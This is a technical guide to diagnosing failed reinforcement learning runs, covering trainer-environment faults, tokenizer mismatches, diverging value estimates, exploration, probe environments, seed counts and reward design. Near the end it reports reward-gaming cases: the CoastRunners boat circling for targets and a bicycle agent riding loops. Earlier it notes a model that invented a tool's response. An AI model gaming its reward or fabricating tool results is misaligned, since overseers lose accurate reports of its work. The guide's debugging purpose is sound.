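These rules are easy to get wrong. The post's own sample code gets the discarding rule backwards for the first step of each batch. *Deep Dive*, by the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, lists which wrappers support which convention. The wrapper that normalises observations supports only the next-step convention. Parallel copies can also lead to swapped data, where the trainer records one copy's observation under another copy's number.

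### Prompts, tokens and tool output

A language model's observation follows a similar path. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lightning v1.0*, describe it for models that run inside a harness, which manages their prompts and tools. The harness selects the messages, a template joins them into one text, and a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens:

prompt = Tokenize(Template(messages))

According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), a missing newline or an extra space in the template can significantly worsen a model once it is in use. Laguna's developers therefore rebuild the conversation with the deployment template after every generation step in training and check that the text matches exactly.

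The trainer can receive different tokens from the ones the model wrote, even when the text is the same. In an example from He and colleagues, a model writes "having" as the tokens "h" and "aving". The harness stores the word as text, and when the tokenizer processes the conversation again for the next turn, it may produce "hav" and "ing" instead. For each token, the trainer divides its probability under the updated model by its probability when the model wrote it, and uses this ratio in the update. *Miles v0.1* (2026) warns that mismatched tokens push this ratio away from 1, and that the update then applies to a sequence of events that never occurred. *AT²PO* (2026) traced a problem in its own training mainly to this effect and removed it by keeping the original tokens.

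That repair can introduce a new fault. Some frameworks paste the original tokens into the stored copy of the next prompt. But if the model received "hav" and "ing" when it wrote its next answer, the trainer has a prompt the model never received. He and colleagues join two turns into one training example only when the tokens match exactly. In their coding runs, only 36% of attempts remained a single training example, partly because the harness can also summarise the conversation or start helper agents.

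Context can also get cut off. In *HealthCraft*, a set of simulated emergency-medicine tasks, duplicated text used up the token budget and pushed out clinical information (Dent, 2026). This was one of six infrastructure bugs, and fixing them coincided with a change in which model looked stronger. It is unclear how much of that change came from the missing context, and the case comes from evaluation rather than training. *RTPO* (2026) describes a related mismatch in training, where the model answers from a shortened conversation but the trainer computes the answer's probability from the full conversation.

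Tool results are observations too. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists tools that report success but return an outdated snapshot, and a model that invented a tool's response instead of waiting for the real one. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected random tool failures while training a travel-planning agent. The agent tolerated mild noise, but its performance clearly fell at a failure rate of 10%.

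In a vision-language model that Verma trained, the trainer and the model assigned different positions to the image tokens. The loss, the quantity that training minimises, looked plausible, but the generated answers were broken. Verma's checks before a run include rendering the template and converting one example to tokens and back. This round trip catches the "having" problem only if it starts from tokens the model generated, because text converted to tokens and back comes out as "having" either way.

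### Gou and Lu's fault-injection experiment

Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, measured which checks catch faults in transport. They defined a boundary fault as a case where the environment receives a different action from the one the trainer sent, or the trainer receives a different observation, reward or end signal from the one the environment returned.

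They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on four simulated tasks: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Pendulum, which requires swinging a rod upright, and Pusher, in which a seven-jointed arm pushes an object to a goal. They tested 21 kinds of boundary fault on each task except Hopper, where they tested 23. Most faults either replaced a value with zero, the previous step's value or another environment copy's value, or rounded it to lower precision. Others clipped actions, skipped steps, added false episode ends, or removed or mislabelled real ones. They applied each fault to a single value, to 1% of values and to every value it could reach, and on Pendulum also to 0.1% and 10% of values. With three random seeds per setting, this came to 900 runs. Two further faults corrupted only the trainer's log of its results.

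Two of the checks used the learning curve. The gain threshold flagged a run if its return improved by less than a preset amount. The seed-spread check compared a run's final return with the average of ten fault-free runs, and flagged the run if the two were more than three standard deviations apart. Unless every value was wrong, the gain threshold caught at most 10% of runs on any task, and the seed-spread check caught at most 21%. When every value was wrong, the gain threshold caught only 33% to 48%.

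Variation between seeds explains much of this. On HalfCheetah, changing one value moved the final return by a median of 85, while the standard deviation between fault-free seeds was 146. On Hopper, the figures were 197 and 259.

Even severe faults could pass the checks. The table shows in how many of three Pendulum runs each check caught a fault that affected every value it could reach. The step ledger, in the last column, compares records from both sides of the boundary.

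| Fault on Pendulum | Gain threshold | Seed spread | Step ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| observations rounded to 16 bits | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| observations one step old | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| observations from another copy | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| observations all zero | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| rewards one step old | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| time limits reported as real endings | 0 | 0 | 3 |

An agent that received every observation one step late still passed the gain threshold on all three seeds, probably because the pendulum moves little in one step.

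Gou and Lu tested each final policy for 50 episodes in a fault-free environment, but this did not expose the faults either. Of the 728 faulty runs that had passed both curve checks, 723 scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free seeds. The other five were all on Pendulum, and there were too few fault-free runs to tell whether the faults or unlucky seeds caused the low scores.

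### Comparing records from both sides

Gou and Lu built the step ledger by putting one recorder around each environment and another on the trainer's side. The environment's recorder stored each observation the environment gave, each action it received and each result it returned. The trainer's recorder stored what the trainer sent and received. Comparing the two records step by step caught all 585 faulty runs on the three tasks where they used the ledger (all except HalfCheetah), and identified the first wrong value each time. The ledger raised no alarm in 81 runs without a boundary fault. It added a median of 3% to training time on Pendulum, and also worked with the environment on a laptop and the trainer on a workstation.

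The perfect score follows from the definition of a boundary fault. Such a fault is a difference between the two sides, so a complete comparison has to find it. The experiment adds evidence that the comparison works in practice, adds little overhead and produces no false alarms.

Two other checks had narrower uses. The final network weights differed from those of a fault-free run on the same seed in 888 of the 900 faulty runs. This comparison requires exactly repeatable training, which was not possible across the laptop and workstation because their simulators' outputs differed in the last digit. A record of each episode's length and return, kept at the environment, caught both log faults and many reward and episode-end faults, but no observation faults. A log kept on the trainer's side caught only the log faults, because its values had already crossed the boundary.

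Language-model agents need a similar check, which compares the agent's account of its actions with the log of tool calls. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) found silent errors that users could notice only by making this comparison.

The step ledger cannot find a fault inside the environment, because both records then contain the same wrong value. In case (b) of the corridor, the ledger catches an old flag if a buffer delayed it on the way to the trainer, but not if code inside the recorded environment produced it. Comparing the flag with the coin's true side catches both. Intentional processing, such as the greyscale conversion, needs a separate check. If the conversion sits between the recorders, the records differ on every step, and if it sits inside the environment's recorder, both records lack the fish.

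### Faults in real libraries

Gou and Lu also collected silent faults from existing software. They found some in Gymnasium, CleanRL and their own code. Users and developers had reported the others in multi-agent libraries.

| Software | What went wrong | Data affected |
|---|---|---|
| RLlib | an agent with no last observation got reward 0 instead of its real reward | reward |
| Tianshou 0.4.2 | rewards earned during the opponent's move disappeared | reward |
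| PettingZoo 1.22 | one-dimensional continuous actions became whole numbers | action |
| SuperSuit | information from the reset overwrote the final observation | final observation |
| MAPPO's wrapper for SMACv2 | the trainer learned from filler steps of dead agents | episode end |
| Gymnasium 1.3 | most episodes lost their first reward and one step in the log | log |
| CleanRL on Gymnasium 1.3 | the log contained no episodes | log |
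| RLlib 2.53 | the log showed one agent's return instead of the sum | log |
| Gou and Lu's specification | the server logged a return of 0 for a client that followed it | log |

The fault in CleanRL appears only after upgrading Gymnasium, because CleanRL specifies an older version. The Gymnasium fault affected the same-step convention, although the Farama Foundation listed the wrapper responsible as supporting that convention. Gou and Lu demonstrated the fault with an environment that gives a reward of 1 on the first step, 2 on the second and so on, and ends after five steps, so every episode has a return of 15. They ran two copies of the environment for three episodes each. The log showed the correct values for each copy's first episode, but a return of 14 and a length of 4 for the other four episodes. Version 1.4 fixed this.

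The same trick works for other logging code. If every step gives a different reward, the size of the error shows which reward is missing.

### When the policy still learns

Nearly all these policies perform normally, but Gou and Lu argue that the faults still matter, mainly because they damage the record of the experiment. Nearly all the faulty runs ended with different weights from the fault-free run, and reward and log faults changed the trainer's reported returns. If a researcher compares two algorithms and only one uses the faulty logging code, the researcher could mistake the logging error for a difference between the algorithms. In the five-step test above, that false difference would be about 7%.

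The logged return can also overstate the agent's performance. When every reward arrived as zero, the log for Pendulum showed a return of 0, the best possible score on that task, while the policies actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639.

Most of the injected faults left the policy about as good as before, so finding an observation fault in a failed run doesn't prove that it caused the failure. The engineer still has to apply the repair test by correcting the fault and training again. If the new agent also fails, the fault was not the source of the failure, or at least not the only one.

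Gou and Lu's experiments were too narrow to show that observation faults are usually harmless. They covered four simulated tasks, with one training program and three seeds. The agents received numerical states instead of images, and a reward at almost every step, so losing 1% of the rewards still left plenty to learn from. The Tianshou fault could do far more harm in a board game, where a player often loses on the opponent's move, because it could delete the only penalty for losing. Gou and Lu list sparse rewards, long episodes, images, replay buffers and real robots as settings where their finding may not hold.

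Whether a fault affects the policy also depends on which data the training program uses. In 12 Hopper runs, the fault changed the final observation after a fall. This program uses final observations only when an episode hits its time limit, so the fault did not change the weights. A different program might have learned from the wrong value.

### Testing for missing information

Sometimes the agent receives every value intact but still lacks information it needs. The full-state test checks for this by training the same algorithm twice, once with the usual observations and once with the environment's full state. In the corridor, adding the coin's true side to the observations raises the return in case (b) from 0.5 to 1.0. In case (c) the flag already gives that information, so the return stays at 0.5.

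*Recurrent Off-policy Baselines for Memory-based Continuous Control* (2021) interpreted failures by comparing how algorithms with memory performed on control tasks with some of the state hidden and with the full state. RDPG diverged when some of the state was hidden but did reasonably well with the full state, apart from one failed seed. This suggested that the missing information was the problem. RTD3 failed on two of five seeds in a pole-balancing task even with the full state, and the paper suggested that the algorithm itself might be brittle.

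*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) selects test tasks by the performance gap between agents with more and less information, using 30 seeds per agent. Its version of the game Battleship shows why "full state" needs a careful definition. The ordinary agent learns only whether its last shot hit. A second agent receives a grid of all its earlier hits and misses, and a third also receives the ships' positions. If the second agent does better than the ordinary one, the ordinary agent needs a better memory. Knowing the ships' positions would help any agent, but the game is meant to hide them, so the third agent's further advantage doesn't by itself indicate a fault.

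The two agents should also differ only in their input. In some of Tao and colleagues' robot tasks, agents with memory that received only joint positions beat agents without memory that received the full state. In those tasks, the type of network mattered more than the missing velocities. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Success in Humanoid Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observation*, trained a simulated humanoid on one-third to two-thirds of its state variables. By using past observations, it performed about as well as the best agents with the full state.

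A large gap is therefore good evidence of missing information, but a small gap is only weak evidence that nothing is missing. The agent may be able to reconstruct the missing information, or the learner may be too weak to use it when it is provided. If the corridor has both (b) and (c), for example, the full state doesn't help even though the flag is useless.

The full state is not available on a real robot. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland et al., 2024) proposes a test for hidden information that needs only the agent's own experience. The test estimates the value of each observation twice, first by averaging the returns that followed it and then by using the target r + γ(1 − d)V(s′), which assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant from the past. If the observations are complete, the two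 estimates agree. Allen and colleagues prove that the estimates almost always differ in a broad class of environments with hidden information.

Their example is a T-shaped maze in which the colour of the starting square shows whether the goal is up or down at the junction. The colour is no longer visible after the first step. Suppose blue means up, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, there is no discounting, and an agent without memory always goes up. The average return is 1 from a blue start and 0 from a red start. But the agent cannot tell the two cases apart at the junction, so the junction's value is 0.5. The second method passes this value back step by step and assigns 0.5 to both starts. These values differ from the average returns by 0.5, which shows that the agent needs to remember the colour.

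The same test would miss case (b) of the corridor. For an agent that always goes right, both methods give 0.5 everywhere, because nothing the agent observes before the reward depends on the coin's side. The test can detect only information that the agent received and then lost.

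## Checking the learning algorithm

If the environment and the observations pass their checks and the agent still earns too little reward, the next thing to check is the learner. Engineers use the word "optimizer" for three different problems, which need different repairs. If the code doesn't do what the algorithm prescribes, the repair is a code change. If the code is right but the settings are unsuitable, such as too high a learning rate (the size of each update), the repair is a search over settings. If a correct implementation with sensible settings fails because the algorithm has limits, the repair is another algorithm, though engineers often say that the algorithm is rarely to blame.

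In case (c) of the corridor, the learner stops exploring too early, which could be due to a coding error, a bad setting or an algorithm unsuited to the task. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021) describes such a coding error. A developer's DQN agent got stuck at a low score on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, because the code always took the action with the highest estimated value and never a random one. The accepted answer on a programming forum added random actions with probability 2^(−k/30) in episode k, which is 50% in episode 30 and 0.1% in episode 300. With 3 in place of 30, the code would have been correct but the setting bad, because exploration would have nearly stopped by episode 30. In some tasks, random exploration fails at any setting.

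### Value estimates that diverge

Many algorithms combine function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. Each is useful, but together they can make the value estimates grow without limit, so textbooks call the combination the deadly triad. With function approximation, one neural network estimates the values of all states, so changing one estimate also changes others. With bootstrapping, the target r + γ(1 − d)V(s′) includes the network's own estimate, V(s′). With off-policy data, the network learns about one policy from another policy's experience, such as old steps in a replay buffer.

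In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) explain the mechanism with an older example. State A leads to state B, and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The approximator has a single weight w and values A at w and B at 2w. An update of A moves w towards the target γ × 2w, so w changes in proportion to

2γw − w = (2γ − 1)w

With γ = 0.99 this is 0.98w, which pushes w further from 0 each time. At a learning rate of 0.1, w grows by 9.8% per update and reaches more than 11,000 times its starting value after 100 updates. Updates of B pull w back towards 0. An agent that learns from its current behaviour makes enough of them to stop this growth, but off-policy data may contain too few.

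To find out how often this happens in practice, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN with 336 combinations of settings on 57 Atari games, three times each. They clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 and used γ = 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. In 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning, at least one estimate exceeded 100.

Plain Q-learning is prone to this because its target uses the highest of several noisy action-value estimates, which is usually too high. If two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the higher estimate averages 0.5. Double Q-learning picks the action with one network and takes its value from an older copy, and only about 10% of its runs produced impossible values. The amount of bootstrapping also mattered. Q-learning's value estimates exceeded 100 in 94% of runs when the target contained one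 real reward before the estimate, compared with 21% when it contained ten.

No run diverged without limit. Estimates often passed a million and later fell back below 100, so an engineer who looks only at the end of a run would miss the high values. Agents with impossible estimates tended to play worse, but some with estimates around 1,000 played reasonably well, probably because their estimates still ranked the actions in roughly the right order.

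The check therefore only requires working out the largest possible value and logging the largest estimate. An estimate above that value doesn't prove that the algorithm is at fault, since losing the signal that an episode has ended can also inflate the estimates.

### Exploration that never finds the reward

Deep Sea, a test in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), isolates exploration. The agent moves down an N × N grid one row per step, choosing left or right each time. Only one of the 2^N policies earns any positive reward, as *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* (2020) points out. For N = 10, an agent that chooses at random finds the reward about once in 1,024 episodes, or roughly ten times in the test's 10,000 episodes. For N = 20, it has about a 1% chance of ever finding the reward, and the test goes up to N = 50. Changing the learning rate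 doesn't help if the agent never receives the reward.

A learner that solves the small grids but fails on the larger ones probably explores too little. In tasks without an adjustable size, the engineer can start some episodes next to the reward. In case (c), an agent that starts in cell 1 with the flag pointing left can reach the coin with one step to the left. If it learns to take that step, the update works and the agent was failing because it explored too little.

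Exploration can also fail because of early bad luck. PyTorch's checklist gives the example of a "submit your work" action. If submitting leads to failure early in training, the agent may learn never to submit anything.

### Networks that stop learning

A network can lose its ability to learn during training. Many networks consist of units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If an update makes a unit's input negative for every observation, the unit always outputs zero. The gradient, which determines the direction and size of training changes, is then zero for the unit's incoming weights. The unit stays inactive, or dormant, unless its inputs change for some other reason. As more units become dormant, the network has fewer working units to fit new experience.

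Primacy bias is a related problem, in which the network fits its earliest experience so closely that it learns little from later experience. Replay buffers encourage this because the earliest steps, which come from a policy that is still close to random, are available for longest and so get used most. For example, if the buffer keeps everything and the trainer draws 256 stored steps at random after every new step, then over a million steps it uses step 1,000 about 256 × ln(1,000,000/1,000) ≈ 1,770 times, but step 500,000 only about 177 times.

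Both problems produce a curve that rises and then flattens, but so do a hard task and a learning rate scheduled to fall to zero. To tell the two problems apart, the engineer can train a new network on the old agent's stored experience. If the new network does better, the experience was good enough and the old network had stopped learning from it. A plausible repair is to reinitialise some of the old network's layers and keep the stored experience. If the new network also fails, the result is unclear, because learning only from stored data is difficult. Counting dormant units gives weaker evidence, since a network may solve an easy task with many units inactive.

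### Groups of answers with equal scores

GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score. Suppose the verifier scores answers 0 or 1 and the model's success rate on a task is p. In a group of eight, all the answers fail with probability (1 − p)⁸ and all succeed with probability p⁸, so the expected share of groups with equal scores is the sum of the two.

| Success rate | All 8 fail | All 8 succeed | Groups that give an update |
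|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 85.1% | 0.0% | 14.9% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 98% | 0.0% | 85.1% | 14.9% |

With 64 tasks per update and a success rate of 2%, fewer than ten groups are useful on average. The average score can hide this problem. A model that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half averages 50%, yet none of its groups gives an update. Logging the share of groups with equal scores is a better check. The size of the gradient is not a reliable substitute, because many training programs also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, and this penalty changes the weights even when the scores within every group are equal.

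Larger groups help because fewer of them contain only failures. At a success rate of 2%, the share of all-failure groups falls from 85% with 8 answers per group to 27% with 64. Partial credit and easier tasks can also help. If easier tasks alone would have prevented the failure, its source is the choice of tasks, even though the flat curve and missing updates look like an optimizer problem.

In a guide to symptoms, Verma therefore treats a flat success rate as a reason to ask whether the model can do the task at all. Verma tried to train a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in whole software projects. Several rounds of work made the training stable, but the model still didn't learn. Verma concluded that the task was beyond a model of that size and turned to distillation, in which a stronger model teaches a weaker one.

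### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how varied a policy's choices are:

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the possible actions, or over the possible next tokens for a language model. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, and probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.06. Training makes successful answers more likely, so entropy normally falls. In an entropy collapse, it falls before the model has found the better answers.

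Suppose only one approach solves a hard task, and the model tries it in 20% of its answers. A group of eight answers then includes the approach 83% of the time. If training on other tasks makes the model's answers more uniform and the approach's share falls to 1%, only 8% of groups include it. The model then rarely receives the reward that would bring the approach back. This is the language-model version of case (c).

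Clipping, the usual safeguard against large updates, can make this worse. PPO and GRPO clip the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, often to between 0.8 and 1.2. With those limits, the incentive to raise a token's probability disappears once it has risen from 1% to 1.2%, or from 60% to 72%, so rare alternatives become more likely only slowly. A modification called Clip-Higher raises only the upper limit.

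Verma's search agent, a language model that uses a search engine, shows how hard it can be to balance entropy. Entropy collapsed at step 30 in the first version of the training run and exploded in the second and third. In the fourth, Clip-Higher alone was not enough. The fifth used Clip-Cov, which excludes from the update some of the tokens that reduce entropy most, and entropy oscillated by shrinking amounts. This is one project, so it doesn't show that Clip-Cov is the right fix elsewhere.

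Low entropy is not a fault in itself. A healthy corridor agent always makes the same move in the same situation, so its entropy is zero. Verma checks entropy together with reward spread and answer length. According to PyTorch's checklist, a sudden jump in entropy usually comes from another problem, such as the learning rate, a badly designed action space or a bug.

### Disagreement between the sampler and the trainer

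Training a language model usually involves two programs. A fast inference engine, the sampler, writes the answers, and the trainer computes the updates. Even with the same weights, the two can assign different probabilities to the same tokens, because they round numbers differently or add them in a different order. The fault is a mismatch between two implementations that should compute the same policy. It is not an observation fault like the "having" example, because the trainer receives the correct tokens.

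Small differences between the trainer's and the sampler's token probabilities add up over a long answer. If the trainer's probability for every token is 0.1% lower than the sampler's, its probability for a 1,000-token answer is 0.999^1,000 = 37% of the sampler's before any update. Random differences partly cancel, but with a standard deviation of 1% per token, the two probabilities for a 1,000-token answer still typically differ by a factor of about 1.4. Training then uses answers that the trainer's version of the policy would generate with different frequencies, so the data is unintentionally off-policy.

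The standard logs may not show a mismatch between the sampler's probabilities and the trainer's. Some trainers recompute the old probabilities themselves instead of using the sampler's, so the logged ratio starts at exactly 1 however large the mismatch is.

Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to tiny rounding differences because a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A rounding difference can change the router's choice, and the token's probability may then jump. Verma found that one method of compressing the sampler's weights changed the choice of experts while the model was generating text. Verma also judged one 8-bit format for the sampler's memory of earlier tokens unsafe for reinforcement learning, but found another 8-bit method safe.

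The engineer can check for a mismatch directly by computing the probabilities of the same answers with both programs before the first update and comparing them token by token. After any change that speeds up sampling, Verma compares the sampler's output with an uncompressed 16-bit version's. For the repair test, the engineer can run a short training job with the slow, precise sampler. If that run learns and the fast one doesn't, the mismatch was the source of the failure.

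### Probe environments

A probe environment is a task that tests a single ability and is small enough for someone to work out the correct values by hand. *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, the guide to AgileRL's open-source training library, recommends five for ordinary agents. The agent should learn the values below in each one.

| Probe | What happens | Correct values | What a failure suggests |
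|---|---|---|---|
| Constant reward | one observation, one action, reward 1 | 1 | error in the value network's loss |
| Dependence on observation | reward −1 after observation 0, +1 after observation 1 | −1 and +1 | value network not learning from its input |
| Discounting | two steps, with a reward of 1 on the second | 0.99 and 1 | error in discounting |
| Choice of action | one observation, two actions with rewards −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 | error in the policy's loss or updates |
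| Action matched to observation | +1 for the matching action, −1 otherwise | +1 and −1 | error in batching, settings or the algorithm as a whole |

The order matters because a learner that cannot estimate the value of a constant reward will also fail the later probes. With DQN, AgileRL allows 3,000 learning steps for the discounting probe and 1,000 for each of the others.

The discounting probe shows how much two numbers can reveal. According to the code in AgileRL's *Probe Environments*, the agent starts with observation 0, earns nothing and moves on to observation 1. It then earns 1 and the episode ends. With γ = 0.99, the correct values are

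V(1) = 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 1

V(0) = 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

If the values are wrong, you can often identify the error from them, because the same two equations give the values that each mistake would produce after enough updates.

| V(0) | V(1) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 1 | no discounting |
| 0 | 1 | trainer treats every step as an ending |
| 99 | 100 | trainer ignores the end signal |
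| 49.7 | 50.3 | trainer ignores the end signal and takes the next episode's start for the next state |
| 1 | 0 | rewards arrive one step late |

Several of these errors can also arise on the way to the trainer, where Gou and Lu's step ledger would find them.

Passing all five probes rules out gross coding errors but is weak evidence that the settings are right, because a learning rate that works with two states may be far too high for a robot. The probes are also too small to show divergence, dormant units or a failure to explore. The corridor is a sensible next step.

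AgileRL has four probes for language models. In the first and simplest, the model must always produce the same digit. In the second, the prompt is a digit and the correct answer is its remainder after division by 3, plus 1, so the correct answer to 7 is 2. The third uses the sum of two digits, and the fourth is a short navigation task over several turns. A model that answers the second probe with a random digit from 1 to 3 is right a third of the time, so in only 4% of groups of eight answers do all eight get the same score. If training fails on this probe, a vanishing signal is unlikely to be the cause.

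The first three of these probes give a positive reward if the correct digit appears anywhere in the text, so a model that always writes "1 2 3" gets full reward on the second, whatever the prompt. Some of AgileRL's scripts also measure exact matches, which would expose this.

### Standard training logs

Some tools classify training logs automatically, but an engineer can learn a lot from four quantities that most training programs record, including entropy.

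KL divergence measures how far an update has moved the policy. If a policy with two equally likely actions changes to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.02. A change to 99% and 1% gives 1.6. A spike means one update changed behaviour drastically, often because the learning rate is too high. If the divergence stays near zero while the return is poor, the policy has stopped changing.

Explained variance shows how well the value network predicts returns:

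EV = 1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G)

where G is the observed return and V the prediction. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than a constant guess, and a negative value means worse than that. This number can separate cases (b) and (c) of the corridor. If the agent always goes right, a good value network reaches an explained variance of 1 in (c), where the flag predicts the return, but stays at 0 in (b), where the flag predicts nothing. For a healthy agent the number is undefined, because every return is 1.0 and there is no variance to explain.

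The gradient norm is the overall size of the gradient. Large spikes suggest unstable learning, and a norm near zero suggests a missing signal. Many programs shrink gradients above a limit, so the log should record the norm before that step. With a limit of 0.5, norms of 0.5 and 50 are both 0.5 afterwards.

According to PyTorch's checklist, the value network's loss often rises early in training because its estimates start near zero and the agent is only beginning to find rewards. A rise at that stage is therefore not necessarily a sign of a problem.

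### Comparison with a trusted implementation

If the probes pass and the logs are inconclusive, the engineer can compare the suspect implementation's results with those of an established implementation of the same algorithm. The comparison is only as reliable as the established implementation, and results from popular libraries differ more than most users expect. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained five implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games with matching settings and five runs per game. Half of the runs with Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI's original code beat a professional human player, compared with fewer than 15% of the runs with RLlib and Tianshou. Tianshou's developers traced their library's poor results to a misleading code example, so a user who followed the official instructions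 would have reproduced them.

The three better implementations also differed from one another in nine games. Testing 56 games at the usual 5% threshold would produce about three such differences by chance, but four of the nine remain significant after correcting for this. In one of those four, Atlantis, the original code averaged 2,088,141 points, against 881,192 and 946,388 for the other two. The difference came from the environment's settings rather than the algorithm, because the original code had a longer limit on episode length. With the same limit as the others, its average fell to 848,218 and the difference disappeared. Hundal and colleagues also removed two differences in how the implementations processed gradients, but neither explained the scores.

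Comparing implementations reveals little about the suspect code when all of them fail, as all five did on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare.

Code that correctly implements an algorithm as published can also underperform. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) compared PPO with an older algorithm, TRPO. PPO's standard code contains nine details that its paper barely mentions or leaves out, such as rescaling rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. The study tested both algorithms with and without such details. The table shows average returns on Hopper.

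| Algorithm | Without the details | With the details |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,043 | 2,466 |
| PPO | 2,142 | 2,513 |

The implementation details added 17% to PPO's return and 21% to TRPO's, while the choice of algorithm made little difference. On Humanoid, a harder task, TRPO with these details outscored standard PPO by 1,030 to 806. Someone who implements PPO from the paper alone and scores 15% below the published figure may therefore have made no mistake.

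For language models, a complete reference run often takes too much compute, so comparing a single update is more practical. *Plumbline*, by Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes Amazon's system for this. It computes the gradients of one training step twice, once with the suspect program and once with the model's official code at higher precision. Rounding always causes some difference, so the system first measures this noise. It then fails a group of weights only if the error is more than four times the noise. In three training frameworks and five models, the system found 61 problems, 32 of them silent.

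Two of the checks that Wen and colleagues use are easy to copy. Before loading a model, they fill every weight with an invalid number, so any weight the loading code skips is obvious. They also train for one step with a learning rate of zero and export the result, which must match the original model exactly. They apply these checks to ordinary supervised training, so a reinforcement learning run also needs checks of its sampling and scoring.

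### How many seeds a claim needs

Two runs with different random seeds can end with very different scores, so chance affects all these comparisons. Engstrom and colleagues trained at least 80 agents for each average in the table above. Their 95% confidence interval for PPO on Hopper, 2,391 to 2,632, implies that individual agents' scores had a standard deviation of about 550, which is larger than any difference in the table.

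The number of seeds depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% threshold, each version needs about

n = 16 (σ/Δ)²

seeds, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. An effect of two standard deviations needs only about four by this formula, and in practice a few more, because so few runs give a poor estimate of σ. An effect of one standard deviation needs 16, and half a standard deviation needs 64. For the difference of 371 between the two versions of PPO on Hopper, the formula gives 35 seeds each. With five seeds each, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 350, so the effect would be hard to tell from noise.

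Hundal and colleagues used five seeds per game, which was enough for their main comparison because they pooled results from 56 games, but five seeds are too few to draw a firm conclusion about a single task. They also repeated an earlier study of settings for another algorithm, DDPG, using a different implementation and five seeds per setting. For two of the study's three conclusions, the original had found one setting best, but the repetition found no clear winner. The different implementation may explain this, but five seeds may also have been too few to detect a real difference.

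Showing that an implementation is broken may take fewer seeds than showing that it is reliable. If a sound implementation fails on one seed in five, it has a 0.8% chance of failing on three seeds in a row. But five successes out of five are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, and 30 out of 30 with a rate of up to 10%.

Few teams can afford 35 training runs of a language model, and many publish results from only one. A single run can show that a method worked once, but not that it beats another method by a few points. Testing the model on more samples measures that model more precisely, but does not show how a second training run would have turned out. Verma found that a ranking based on 36 test samples changed when the test grew to 500. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 samples and 2.2 with 500.

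## Checking the reward

If the environment, the observations and the learning algorithm have all passed their checks and the agent still misbehaves or earns nothing, the next thing to check is the reward.

### Bonuses that pay for going in circles

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most people take its goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent trained on the game, which the company had included in an internal racing benchmark. The developers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its movement to hit them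 just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

This agent's learning curve would look successful. The targets reappear by design, so no part of the game malfunctioned, and a reward for finishing the race would have prevented the failure. The failure therefore counts as a reward problem under the repair test.

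The developers in the boat race adopted an existing score, but Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) designed their own reward in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to balance a bicycle while riding it to a goal. A beginner that keeps falling over will almost never reach a distant goal by luck, so it helps to add rewards for progress along the way, which is called reward shaping. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the agent received reward for staying upright and for moving towards the goal but no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in a stable loop.

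Suppose the bonus is 1 for each metre the bicycle gets closer to the goal, which is 1,000 metres away. If the agent rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, half of each lap brings the bicycle about 60 metres closer and earns about 60. The other half takes it back without a penalty. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 once, so circling has earned more after 17 laps, and the agent can keep circling to earn more.

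A soccer robot on the same list earned reward for touching the ball. It learned to stand at the ball and vibrate against it as fast as possible.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

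F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and the agent receives it on top of the ordinary reward.

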